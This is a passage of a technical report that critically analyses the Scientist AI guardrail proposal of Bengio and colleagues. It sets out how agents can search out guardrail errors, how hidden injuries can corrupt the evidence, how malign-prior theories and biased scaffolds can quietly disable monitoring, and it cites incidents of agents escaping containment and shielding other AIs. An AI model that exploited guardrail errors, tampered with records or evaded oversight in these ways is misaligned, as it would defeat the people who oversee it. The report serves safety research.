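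The formula can also be used to compare different kinds of search. If the rewards differ only by normally distributed errors, a policy that moves K nats away from the original model gains at most s√(2K) in average error. The best of N theories had the same limit, with ln N in place of K. So letting a chatbot move 13.8 nats from its original model creates about as much opportunity to exploit errors as picking the best of a million answers.

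In a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the original model's answers. They then optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how far it had moved by its divergence from the original model. The real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve. If the curve were exactly quadratic, the whole gain would be gone by the time the policy had moved twice the distance to the peak.

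This fall in the real reward is worse than the normal-error model predicts. Suppose the real reward and the error both vary normally and independently across answers, with the same standard deviation. Half of any gain in the proxy would then be real, however hard the search, and the real reward would never fall. A falling curve means that the proxy's mistakes are concentrated among bad answers, so a long enough search moves from good answers to bad ones. If learned likelihoods behave the same way, the figures in the table are too optimistic about long searches.

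Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* gives a familiar example from products people use. Training on human approval rewards flattery, because raters often score text that agrees with them above text that is true. The raters' mistake is systematic, and training finds it without anyone intending it.

### Searching a perfect Bayesian model

A search can cause trouble even when the likelihood is exact. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that maximizes reward but is penalized for departing from a model of trusted people. The model predicts what those people would do, using exact Bayesian inference with a prior that favours short programs. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing anything terrible, since the trusted people wouldn't.

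One problem is that learning to imitate people makes the model accurate on average over the situations and actions that people choose, and this average is a poor guide to what an agent can do in unusual cases. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The divergence from the people to the model is then only 0.005 nats. An agent that takes the action 0.5 per cent of the time can match the model perfectly, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do.

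Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. For every program that models the people, there is a second program that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, because they have made the same predictions so far. Only the prior can, by penalizing the second program for its extra length. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the model still gives about one part in a million of its weight to reward-seeking behaviour after the event. The agent can then pursue its reward almost perfectly while diverging from the model by at most 13.9 nats over its whole lifetime.

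More training data does not fix this quickly. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, gives worse results even with a perfect model of the trusted people.

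They also ran a test with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the model of trusted behaviour. It tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. One step of the proof is that reward-seeking policies are simple, and the test also can't show whether this matters in practice.

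The result applies only partly to the Scientist AI. In the theorem, the model's uncertainty works in the agent's favour, because the agent may take any action the model can't rule out. But a guardrail estimates harm, so if it can't rule out harm in an unfamiliar situation, its estimate should rise and it should block the action. This protection depends on the guardrail being uncertain where its likelihoods may be wrong. The network has the fewest records to correct its likelihoods in new situations, so s is probably larger there, and a search for high-scoring mistakes would tend to lead towards them.

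### An agent behind the guardrail

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues ended their list of open problems by asking how to make sure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". In the 2026 design, the scaffold can also ask an untrusted agent for proposals, which the guardrail then approves or rejects.

With the exact posterior, recommending the solvent raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6 nats, well above the abstention threshold of 3. If the guardrail's estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a randomly worded recommendation passes about once in 1,500 times. An agent that tries 1,000 different plans with the same effect, each with its own independent error, has nearly an even chance that at least one will pass. An agent with no hostile purpose can carry out this search simply by trying another plan whenever the guardrail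 rejects one. A wider margin or a second, independent network would make a lucky pass rarer, but would also block useful answers more often.

Agents are also becoming better at searching. In his September post, written to explain incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, Bengio describes a trained agent as approximately searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. He expects larger models with longer training to search more effectively. Under the square-root formula, going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the guardrail's largest error by about 41 per cent, so cutting its typical error by 30 per cent would make up for it. That holds only if the errors are roughly normal. An agent trained for a long time against one guardrail could also learn where its errors are, which is more effective than trying plans at random.

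The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover this case. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantee of caution "is distributional", and they list adversarial queries as outside the paper's scope. For any fixed mix of queries, we can reasonably hope that more training will make overconfident answers rare. But an agent can shift its queries towards whatever mistakes the current network makes. Queries that make up one part in a million of ordinary use could then make up most of what the agent submits.

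In principle, enough training would solve this too. Queries have a limited length, so there are finitely many, and if the error on each one shrinks to zero, there will eventually be no mistakes left to find. But there are so many possible queries that any real network will stop training long before then.

Searching also weakens the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues illustrate that argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harm would require the guardrail to make a mistake at each of 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Suppose instead that the chatbot can choose among several harmful replies at each moment, and that the guardrail's mistakes on them are independent. Harm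 then requires the guardrail to be wrong about only one reply at each moment, so more Predictors would allow it.

| Replies available at each moment | Chance that the guardrail misjudges at least one | Chance of this at all 10,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 10⁻¹⁰²⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 99.3% | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 65% |

With 1,000 replies to choose from, 65 per cent of Predictors could let the harm through, even though each makes a mistake on only 1 per cent of replies. The theorem would still be correct, but its premise that dangerous Predictors are rare would be false. The chatbot supplies the coordination that a randomly trained Predictor lacks. These figures are illustrative, as Bengio and colleagues say of their own, and shared errors between replies would reduce the effective number of choices. But they show that the danger can rise suddenly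 as the number of attempts grows, so a strict limit on attempts may reduce the danger more than a small improvement in accuracy.

The definition of harm comes under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that can "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They say their definition need not be perfect, because only the guardrail and their analysis use it. This is much less reassuring when an agent sits behind the guardrail than when the Predictor answers questions from ordinary users, because the agent's search puts pressure on the definition itself.

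An agent can also change the evidence. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues compared a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that somebody recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so the data never change the odds between them. An agent that caused an injury and kept it out of the records would produce data that favour the second theory. If a clean record after an injury has a probability of 1 per cent under the first theory and 99 per cent under the second, each hidden injury shifts the log odds by 4.6 nats towards the second, under which hidden injuries don't count as harm. An exact likelihood doesn't prevent this, because the records themselves are false.

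Contextualization offers some defence against simpler attacks, such as instructions hidden in documents, because the Predictor receives such an instruction as a fact about the document's author rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against hidden instructions and poisoned training data, though not against attacks that affect the training data as a whole or the contextualizer. Contextualization does less against an agent that searches for numerical errors, because the Predictor still has to judge how much weight each record deserves, and the agent can show it true records that it misjudges.

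## Whether a wrong posterior can behave like an agent

An agent that probes a guardrail for mistakes has a goal. Without the agent, the mistakes remain, and they could in principle have the same effect as a goal by pushing the system's answers towards one particular outcome in the world.

### Why an error is not in itself a goal

A network that misreads "toxic" gives the same wrong score every time, whoever asks and whatever happens afterwards. Its posterior is wrong but is still a function of the data. A fixed function can still have a goal. A trained chess program is a fixed function of the board position, and it plays to win because its training kept whatever led to wins. The argument therefore has to rest on where the error came from. Training keeps a wrong likelihood because it fits the records well enough or because nothing in the records contradicts it, and not for its effects, since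 consequence invariance removes every signal of those effects.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an outsider could recognize a goal when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They compare this to finding a needle in a haystack, which can be done reliably only with some signal of getting closer. By this test the solvent error is not a goal. It lets people get hurt, but the network would not steer its users towards another poison if a regulator banned the solvent.

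Bengio and colleagues also sketch a training loss that would keep the consequences of the network's forecasts from influencing its training. One part uses the records to train the network's beliefs about the past, including its interpretation of theories. The other part trains forecasts from those beliefs without changing them. The misreading of "toxic" would still affect the forecasts, but the forecasts could not change how the network interprets the word. They have not yet shown that this split satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

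### The theorem on dangerous Predictors

Training could still produce a harmful network by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this at every step of training.

The designers begin by choosing a harmful event H. In one of the paper's examples, the system copies its weights to an outside server or persuades its operators to switch off monitoring. The residual risk of a Predictor Q is the amount by which deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with a system that always abstains:

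a(Q) = max{0, logit Pₙ(H | do(deploy Q)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(always abstain))}

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). If H has a probability of 0.1 per cent when the system always abstains and 1 per cent when it answers, the residual risk is 2.3 nats. A Predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds a limit that the designers set for the whole deployment. The exact posterior Pₙ measures the risk, so a hazard that the records don't reveal cannot make a Predictor dangerous in this sense.

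A loss band is the set of all Predictors whose training loss J falls within one narrow range. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers draw networks at random, before training. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. The theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Training favours low-loss networks, which random draws almost never produce. The bands remove this difference by comparing each trained network only with random networks of similar loss. The following numbers are invented, with C_bad set to 50.

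| Loss band | Dangerous fraction before training | Highest possible fraction after training | Share of trained networks in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5% |
| Middle | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% |
| Low | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 80% |

The average of the third column, weighted by the fourth, gives a probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. This average cannot exceed the third column's largest entry, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is C_bad × R_shell, no matter how training shifts networks between the bands.

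This is the whole proof, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is only algebra once we assume the limit on enrichment, their name for the increase within a band. The substantive claims are the assumptions that make the bound small.

| Assumption | Reason that Bengio and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| The loss is zero only at the exact posterior | They require this of any loss that developers use |
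| The prior and the data favour no particular outcome | Bayes' rule weighs theories only by how well they explain the records, and slanting the data towards one outcome would be hard to do and unlikely to happen by accident |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | The harms in question need many errors that fit together, and few patterns of error do |
| Training enriches them only modestly | No signal points towards them, so only an accidental correlation could |

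The theorem is not intended to cover honest but uncoordinated mistakes, misuse by people, hostile queries, agentic software built around the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and excludes "one-off honest mistakes".

### Errors that coordinate without a plan

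The exclusion of uncoordinated mistakes covers fewer likelihood errors than it appears to. "Coordinated" in the 2026 paper describes the pattern of the errors, which can arise without a planner.

Let H be the event that a solvent injures at least 50 people. The true injury rate is 1 per cent, and 10,000 users ask separately whether they may use the solvent. The network's likelihood is biased towards the theory that the rate is 0.01 per cent, so the guardrail approves all 10,000 recommendations. Under the exact posterior, the expected number of injuries is 100 and H is almost certain. The Predictor is dangerous by the formal definition, and reaching H took thousands of false negatives in the same direction. But they all came from one unintended error in the likelihood, repeated for each user.

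The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare does not fit well when errors share a cause. If errors are independent, the chance of 10,000 particular mistakes is negligible, which is how Bengio and colleagues reached 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for their mental-health chatbot. Suppose instead that one Predictor in 1,000 misreads some word in a way that makes each mistake 99.99 per cent likely. All 10,000 mistakes then occur together in 37 per cent of these Predictors, or about one Predictor in 2,700 overall. The theorem does not assume independence, but the intuition that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare depends on errors being mostly independent.

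An appendix to the paper treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each possible query. The loss fixes the vector's length, and danger depends on how much of its squared length lies along the harm queries. If 10,000 of a million queries are about harm, a vector with a random direction has 1 per cent of its squared length there on average. If danger requires 2 per cent, the fraction of directions that are dangerous is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

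However, Bengio and colleagues have to subtract three quantities from this margin. The first allows for the number of different error patterns that could produce H, the second for accidental hints during training, such as gradients that happen to correlate with danger, and the third for any tendency of the random starting networks to be dangerous more often than under a neutral draw. They expect the first two to grow at most in proportion to the number of harm queries. The margin in the example is about 1,960 nats. If the first two quantities each equalled the number of harm queries, they alone would total 20,000 nats, and the bound would exceed one and be uninformative. If danger required 20 per cent of the squared length instead of 2 per cent, the margin would be about 214,000 nats and the bound would be tiny again, provided that the starting networks were close to neutral. The result therefore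 depends on how concentrated a dangerous error must be, which the paper does not estimate.

The paper also concedes that the margin can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks of equal loss vary freely. A misread word is a likely example, because changing how the network reads one word changes thousands of answers at once. The paper replies that such a misreading must still be rare within its band, that training does not reward it for letting H happen, and that it should conflict with paraphrases and logical implications. Checking for those conflicts would catch many misreadings, but not a consistent one, such as reading "toxic" as a 95 per cent death rate. Training could also make a misreading common without rewarding its consequences, if the text that every network learns from encourages it. The language models that Igoe and colleagues tested on biology tended to make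 the same errors as one another.

The guardrail can also fail at the start of training, because it compares two estimates. If an untrained network gives H a probability of 50 per cent whether or not the system answers, the excess is zero and the guardrail approves everything an untrusted chatbot proposes. This undercuts Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that initial probabilities near 50 per cent favour caution because overlooking a harm requires a low estimate. If untrained networks behave this way, R_shell would be close to one, because it is the largest fraction over all bands, including those that hold only untrained networks. The refined version in the appendix avoids this problem, because it weights each band by how often training visits it.

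Developers can try to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from independent starting points, then searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim by finding many dangerous networks, but it could not confirm the claim. For a learned likelihood, developers could also sort the dangerous networks by cause to see whether a few shared misreadings account for most of them.

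### A likelihood learned from human text and feedback

All of this assumes that the loss measures distance from the exact posterior. If the likelihood instead comes from a language model trained on human text and then on human approval, the loss reaches zero at the learned posterior. The algebra of the theorem still holds, but its premise that dangerous Predictors are rare can fail at the lowest losses. If a guardrail that used the learned posterior would let H through, nearly every Predictor close enough to that posterior would do the same. Almost all the networks in the lowest loss band would then be dangerous, R_shell would approach one, and further training would lead towards dangerous Predictors.

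The limit result that Bengio and colleagues tell sceptics of the theorem to rely on instead fails for the same reason. It requires the Predictor to approach the exact posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the design as starting from a non-agentic network with random weights and ending at a non-agentic idealized scientist who cares only about understanding. They see the remaining difficulty as keeping goals out during training. With a corrupted likelihood, the endpoint is no longer safe, even if no goals enter during training.

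A corrupted target can also carry traces of goals. Consequence invariance bars any reward for an output's effects on people, but a language model tuned on human approval was trained with such rewards. If that model defines the loss, those rewards influence the new model too, even if its own training run includes none.

Suppose the records and the prior favor neither the theory that a treatment will help future patients nor the theory that it will harm them. The exact posterior then gives each theory a probability of 50%. A model that learned to please its raters might score the hopeful theory 0.5 nats higher, which would raise that theory's probability to 62% in the learned posterior. The raters' preferences would then have broken the symmetry between interchangeable futures that the exact posterior respects.

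Imitation of human text could have a similar effect. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the Scientist AI within a wider system of safety controls, suggests that imitated human drives could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. If a model with this tendency supplied the likelihood for a guardrail over AI agents, its errors would favour the agents in every log the guardrail assessed. If a log of 100 entries supports sabotage at odds of 10 to 1, a bias of 0.05 nats per entry towards innocence adds up to 5 nats and lowers the probability of sabotage from 91 per cent to 6 per cent.

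Whether this posterior behaves like an agent depends on how the language model produces its scores. A constant tilt favors the raters' preferences but cannot adapt when circumstances change. But a language model that reasons about each score could adapt it to the situation, and a Predictor that learned to match those scores would also learn the adaptations. The Predictor would then learn in training the coordination that the theorem treats as a rare accident.

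This route exists only because of likelihood error. The main answer in the safety case is that the full design does not start from a pretrained language model, but the short-term guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 does. Even in the full design, if a language model did the contextualization, its biases could determine which sentences count as measurements and which as somebody's claims.

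*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that training on human data still leads to an AI that can play a malicious character. This is a strong objection to a likelihood taken from a language model. It is weaker against the full design, which treats a malicious character's words as facts about that character. However, no one has yet shown at scale that a network trained this way does this.

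### A theory with a strategist inside it

The posterior could also give weight to a theory that contains an agent. The best-known version of this worry concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data. Like the prior Bengio suggested in 2024, it gives more weight to shorter ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", and Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in detail.

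Some short programs simulate whole worlds, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their world's output to match that person's data exactly until a false prediction would serve their aims. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use that would invite this, in which people ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after a year's thought and act on the answer without waiting.

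Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains why he used to doubt that this would be an attack. He reasoned that if correct reasoning leads us to conclude that we may be living in a simulation whose makers will interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously, and the prior is not mistaken. He has since partly changed his mind. A commenter on his post suggests that the problem concerns decisions more than beliefs, since someone could assign the simulation some probability and still refuse to act as its makers want.

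Computing power is also disputed. In the discussion under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic objected that the simulated beings would need to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computation than the predictor takes to run. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. Both sides accept that a malign theory has to predict the data more efficiently than the system that considers it. That is hard for a theory that must fit inside a network with limited computing power, which supports Bengio and colleagues' claim that a hidden agent would predict the records worse.

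The argument applies to the Scientist AI because its theories are programs of unrestricted length and its prior favours short ones. The 2026 paper replies that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one itself. If such a theory dominated the posterior, people could discover it by questioning the Predictor about its explanations. The theory would also make the guardrail more cautious, because an accurate description of a malicious agent assigns a high probability to the harm that agent does.

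The last point holds for an agent that the theory places in the world. Christiano's beings are outside that world and choose the theory's predictions, including its prediction of harm, which they would set low. Even a theory that places the agent in the world can lower the estimate of harm. Suppose a theory explains the injury reports about the solvent as the invention of a rival company, and so implies that the solvent is safe. Suppose also that this theory puts the risk at 0.01 per cent, the same as when the system abstains, and the honest theory puts it at 1 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 3 nats then stops blocking the recommendation once the conspiracy theory holds more than about 81 per cent of the posterior.

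Two further requirements in the 2026 design make a sudden betrayal harder to express. Every future event must follow the same causal mechanism as some past event, and released predictions can't cause the training records. A theory therefore can't give the world new laws on the day of deployment. It could still contain one unchanging mechanism with a built-in condition, such as "behave normally unless the answer matters". This might take 20 or so extra bits, which is a small obstacle.

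Likelihood error isn't necessary for this route, but it makes the danger worse. With an exact likelihood, a malign theory that imitates an honest one keeps its prior odds against the honest one, but with a learned likelihood it can gain. Theories about hidden schemers may be especially likely to gain, because a clever enough schemer could have arranged almost any record. Coherent probabilities sum to 1 over the possible outcomes, so a theory that allows for every outcome must give each one a lower probability, but a network that scores records one at a time may not enforce this. If its scores for a conspiracy theory summed to 1.05 while those for an honest theory summed to 1, the conspiracy theory could gain up to 0.049 nats per record on average, which would cancel a ten-bit penalty in the prior after about 140 records. One could test for this by scoring the same records under pairs of theories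 that make identical predictions, only one of which mentions a hidden actor.

### Goals added by the surrounding software

In the third route, the scaffold acts, so a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility, which requires neither a corrupted target nor a malign theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the programme, concludes that the absence of a scaffold is therefore a matter of governance and not a property of the system, since no theorem about training can stop people from adding one. As evidence, the note quotes a concession that software can easily add goals, but in the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues those words describe ordinary language models trained on human text. The objection doesn't depend on the quotation, because the 2026 paper makes much the same point about its own system.

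Bengio now intends to add a scaffold himself. In an April 2026 interview, he told Rob Wiblin that his earlier presentations had focused too much on non-agentic uses, when the world is demanding agents. He said that an honest predictor, once built, can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that these estimates can be turned into a policy. The scaffold proposes actions, queries the Predictor about each and takes the one with the highest probability.

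In this arrangement a likelihood error does become part of a goal. Write ε(a) for the error, in nats, in the Predictor's log-probability that action a succeeds. Then the software chooses the action that maximizes

log Q(success | do(a)) = log Pₙ(success | do(a)) + ε(a)

Its designers wrote the first term on the right. Nobody wrote the second, but the software pursues it just as consistently.

*AI Safety* gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch. Suppose one patch has a 90 per cent chance of working without an outage, while another has an 85 per cent chance and also switches off part of the monitoring. Unmonitored systems have fewer failures on record because nobody was there to record them, so the network overrates the second patch by 0.1 nats, scoring it at 94 per cent, and the scaffold picks it. If the error applies to every such choice, the system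 will keep disabling its own monitoring, which random mistakes would rarely cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest a sign for recognising a goal, and by that sign the system has the goal of avoiding oversight, even though the Predictor has no preferences and the code contains nothing about monitoring.

A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an older forum discussion, claimed that a failure in an advanced "tool" is "mostly indistinguishable" from a failure in an "agent". This is overstated for a Predictor that only answers questions, because a biased answer doesn't adapt to get around obstacles. The claim seems about right once software searches over actions and uses that Predictor to evaluate them.

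*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that even a system without a scaffold could cause the same trouble through its advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The Predictor only assigns probabilities, so the steps would have to come from the Explainer, the scaffold or a person. But the guardrail would then have to recognize that releasing the plan is harmful, and there are few records to correct its likelihoods for a kind of agent that nobody has built.

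The same post argues that a system that cannot act will fall behind in science, and that passive data can't show which of two things causes the other. One commenter answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes come before their effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The records also include experiments that people have carried out, which are interventions even though the Predictor did not make them. The objection still partly applies where no one has run the experiment that would decide the question. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this consequence. When two theories fit everything seen so far, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right.

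To meet the demand for action, the 2026 paper separates the component that acts from the component that must stay honest. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations, but only to reduce the Predictor's error on the current question. The results enter as context and never train the Predictor to influence the world through its requests. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its objective must be a lower training loss, not an effect in the world. These rules keep goals out of the Predictor's weights, but they do not affect ε(a), which arises from the Predictor's ordinary mistakes when the scaffold starts choosing between actions in the world.

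*AI Safety* would therefore add independent verification and operational controls around the whole system. In the patch example, a simple rule that no patch may change the monitoring would prevent the harm without correcting the likelihood, but such a rule would work only for an error that somebody had foreseen.

Bengio told Wiblin that nearly the same mathematics can provide the same kind of guarantee for an agent built on the Predictor. The July 2026 paper does not prove this, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. A proof would have to bound ε(a) for every action the software might compare, including those that rarely appear in training, because choosing the highest score favours the actions the network overrates most.

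## Bounds on harm with an exact and with a learned likelihood

Nobody has proved such a bound for a learned Predictor, but a related proof exists for a guardrail with an exact posterior. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues looked for a way to bound the probability of harm under the true theory when nobody knows which theory is true. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose theories all fit the data, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if the correct member expects harm and most of the others don't. But an action that even the most pessimistic member considers safe must be safe, because the correct member can't be more pessimistic.

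Theories vary widely in plausibility, and for almost any action at least one predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to exclude theories below some level of plausibility while keeping the true one.

### Independent data

We saw that with independent observations the posterior of the true theory T tends to one, if T has a prior above zero and no two theories make identical predictions. From some point on, T is therefore more probable than every rival, and a simple rule is safe. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior by h, the probability of harm that the theory gives to the proposed action. It then uses the h of the theory with the largest product. If we call that theory C,

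P(T | data) × h(C) ≥ P(C | data) × h(C) ≥ P(T | data) × h(T)

The first step holds because T has the highest posterior, and the second because C has the largest product. Dividing by P(T | data) shows that C gives at least as high a probability of harm as the truth.

Suppose the true theory T has a posterior of 0.6 and gives a 1 per cent probability of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.1 and gives 20 per cent. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.006 for T and 0.02 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 20 per cent, which is too high but safe. The rule can fail if T does not yet have the highest posterior. If T has a posterior of 0.05 and gives a 10 per cent probability of harm, while a rival has 0.95 and gives 1 per cent, the products are 0.005 and 0.0095. The guardrail then uses 1 per cent, although the true probability is 10 per cent.

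The theorem guarantees that T eventually takes the lead, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. In the solvent example, the data favoured the true theory by about 0.000036 nats per record, so a rival that started out 1,000 times as probable would keep its lead for about 190,000 records on average. The guardrail can't check whether T has taken the lead, because T is unknown. The theorem also assumes independent observations, which is unrealistic for an agent, whose actions affect what it observes next.

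### Data of any kind

If the data are not independent, T may never have the highest posterior, and unlucky data can lower its posterior permanently. Bengio and colleagues use the inverse of the posterior, W = 1/P(T | data), to prove a limit on how far it can fall.

Suppose the toxicologist's compound really is toxic. Her prior for toxicity is 0.10, so W starts at 10. If the next fish dies, the posterior rises to 0.31 and W falls to 3.25. If it lives, the posterior drops to 0.027 and W rises to 37. Under the true theory the fish dies with probability 0.8, so the average of W after the observation is 0.8 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 37, which is still exactly 10.

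This holds generally. Let M(z) be the probability of observation z averaged over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies W by M(z)/P(z | T). Averaging over the observations that T itself predicts gives

E[new W] = Σ P(z | T) × W × M(z) / P(z | T) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W

where the sums run over the observations that T allows. The two factors of P(z | T) cancel, and the probabilities M(z) add up to at most one. Statisticians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

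A supermartingale that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value (Ville's inequality, 1939). Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1 in 10 chance of growing tenfold, a buyer who waited until then to sell would make money on average, which is impossible with such a share. Setting k = 1/d gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − d, the posterior of T never falls below d times its prior. If the compound is toxic, the toxicologist has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever seeing her posterior for toxicity drop below 0.005, no matter how many fish she tests or how often she checks.

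The limit is nearly tight. Suppose T has a prior of 0.001 and gives a particular first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. Under T, the observation occurs with probability 5 per cent. The posterior of T then falls to about 0.00005, which is 0.05 times its prior, and stays there.

Two limits on harm follow. The cruder one divides the largest product of posterior and h by d × P(T). With a prior of 0.001 and d = 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,000, so the limit is often above one and therefore useless.

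The better bound uses a credible set. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than d × P(T), then with probability at least 1 − d the true theory's posterior always stays above α. In that case the true theory is always in the set, because the combined posterior can't exceed one, and the highest h in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

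The following four theories are invented. The third column shows the quantity that the guardrail compares with α.

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior as a share of the running total | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.2500 | 0.26 | 0.1% |
| C | 0.0495 | 0.05 | 1% |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 40% |

Averaging over the posterior gives a probability of harm of 0.10 per cent. The rule for independent data selects theory C and gives 1 per cent. A credible set with a cutoff of 0.01 also gives 1 per cent. Lowering the cutoff to just under 0.00005 adds theory D to the set and raises the result to 40 per cent. If D is true, only the credible set with the lower cutoff gives enough warning.

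The 2026 guardrail uses the average, which gives little weight to a theory like D, so the 2024 theorem does not cover this guardrail. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that a guardrail with the exact posterior is safe enough.

The credible set also gives some protection against tampering. Accurate records can't distinguish a theory in which H means harm from one in which H means recorded harm. With a low enough cutoff, both theories are likely to stay in the set while the records remain accurate. If the first theory counts interference with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any false record has shifted the odds.

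### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. A known list of ten zeros and ones described each arm's features, and a hidden list of the same length determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both lists had a one, and each reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,024 possible hidden lists were the theories, all equally probable at the start.

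The machine exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a limit set near the average reward of a typical best arm. An arm whose average reward equaled the limit caused an explosion half the time, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards and played for at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removed any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a threshold. If it removed all of them, the episode ended.

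| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Exact, under the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Rule for independent data | The theory with the largest product | About as cautious as a credible set with a low cutoff |
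| Credible set | The highest estimate in the set | Rejects almost everything at low cutoffs, rarely rejects anything at high ones |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying. At intermediate cutoffs, the credible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem therefore gave no clear practical benefit in this test, although it provides a guarantee that the average lacks.

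The guarantee is also weak at most cutoffs. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees an estimate at least as high as the truth 95 per cent of the time only if the cutoff is about 0.00005 or lower. Above 0.001 it guarantees nothing. In a separate run with random actions and no guardrail, the estimates at the larger cutoffs were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a large cutoff usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so a developer who measured only how often the estimate was high enough would miss the failures on the more dangerous ones.

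The simulation computed every posterior exactly, so it shows how the guardrails behave with a perfect likelihood. A co-author introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on a forum as mathematics plus toy experiments that assume access to a Bayesian oracle, and agreed that obtaining the oracle is probably the hard part.

### Correcting the cutoff for a learned likelihood

The proof needs exact probabilities so that P(z | T) cancels and each theory's probabilities for the possible observations sum to one. If the network scores T correctly but its scores for a dominant rival sum to 1.1, W can rise by 10 per cent per observation on average, and the posterior of T no longer has a guaranteed minimum.

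The 2024 paper does not correct the bound for such errors. The correction below is this report's own derivation. Let eᵢ be the network's total error, in nats, in the log-likelihood of theory i over all the data. Then

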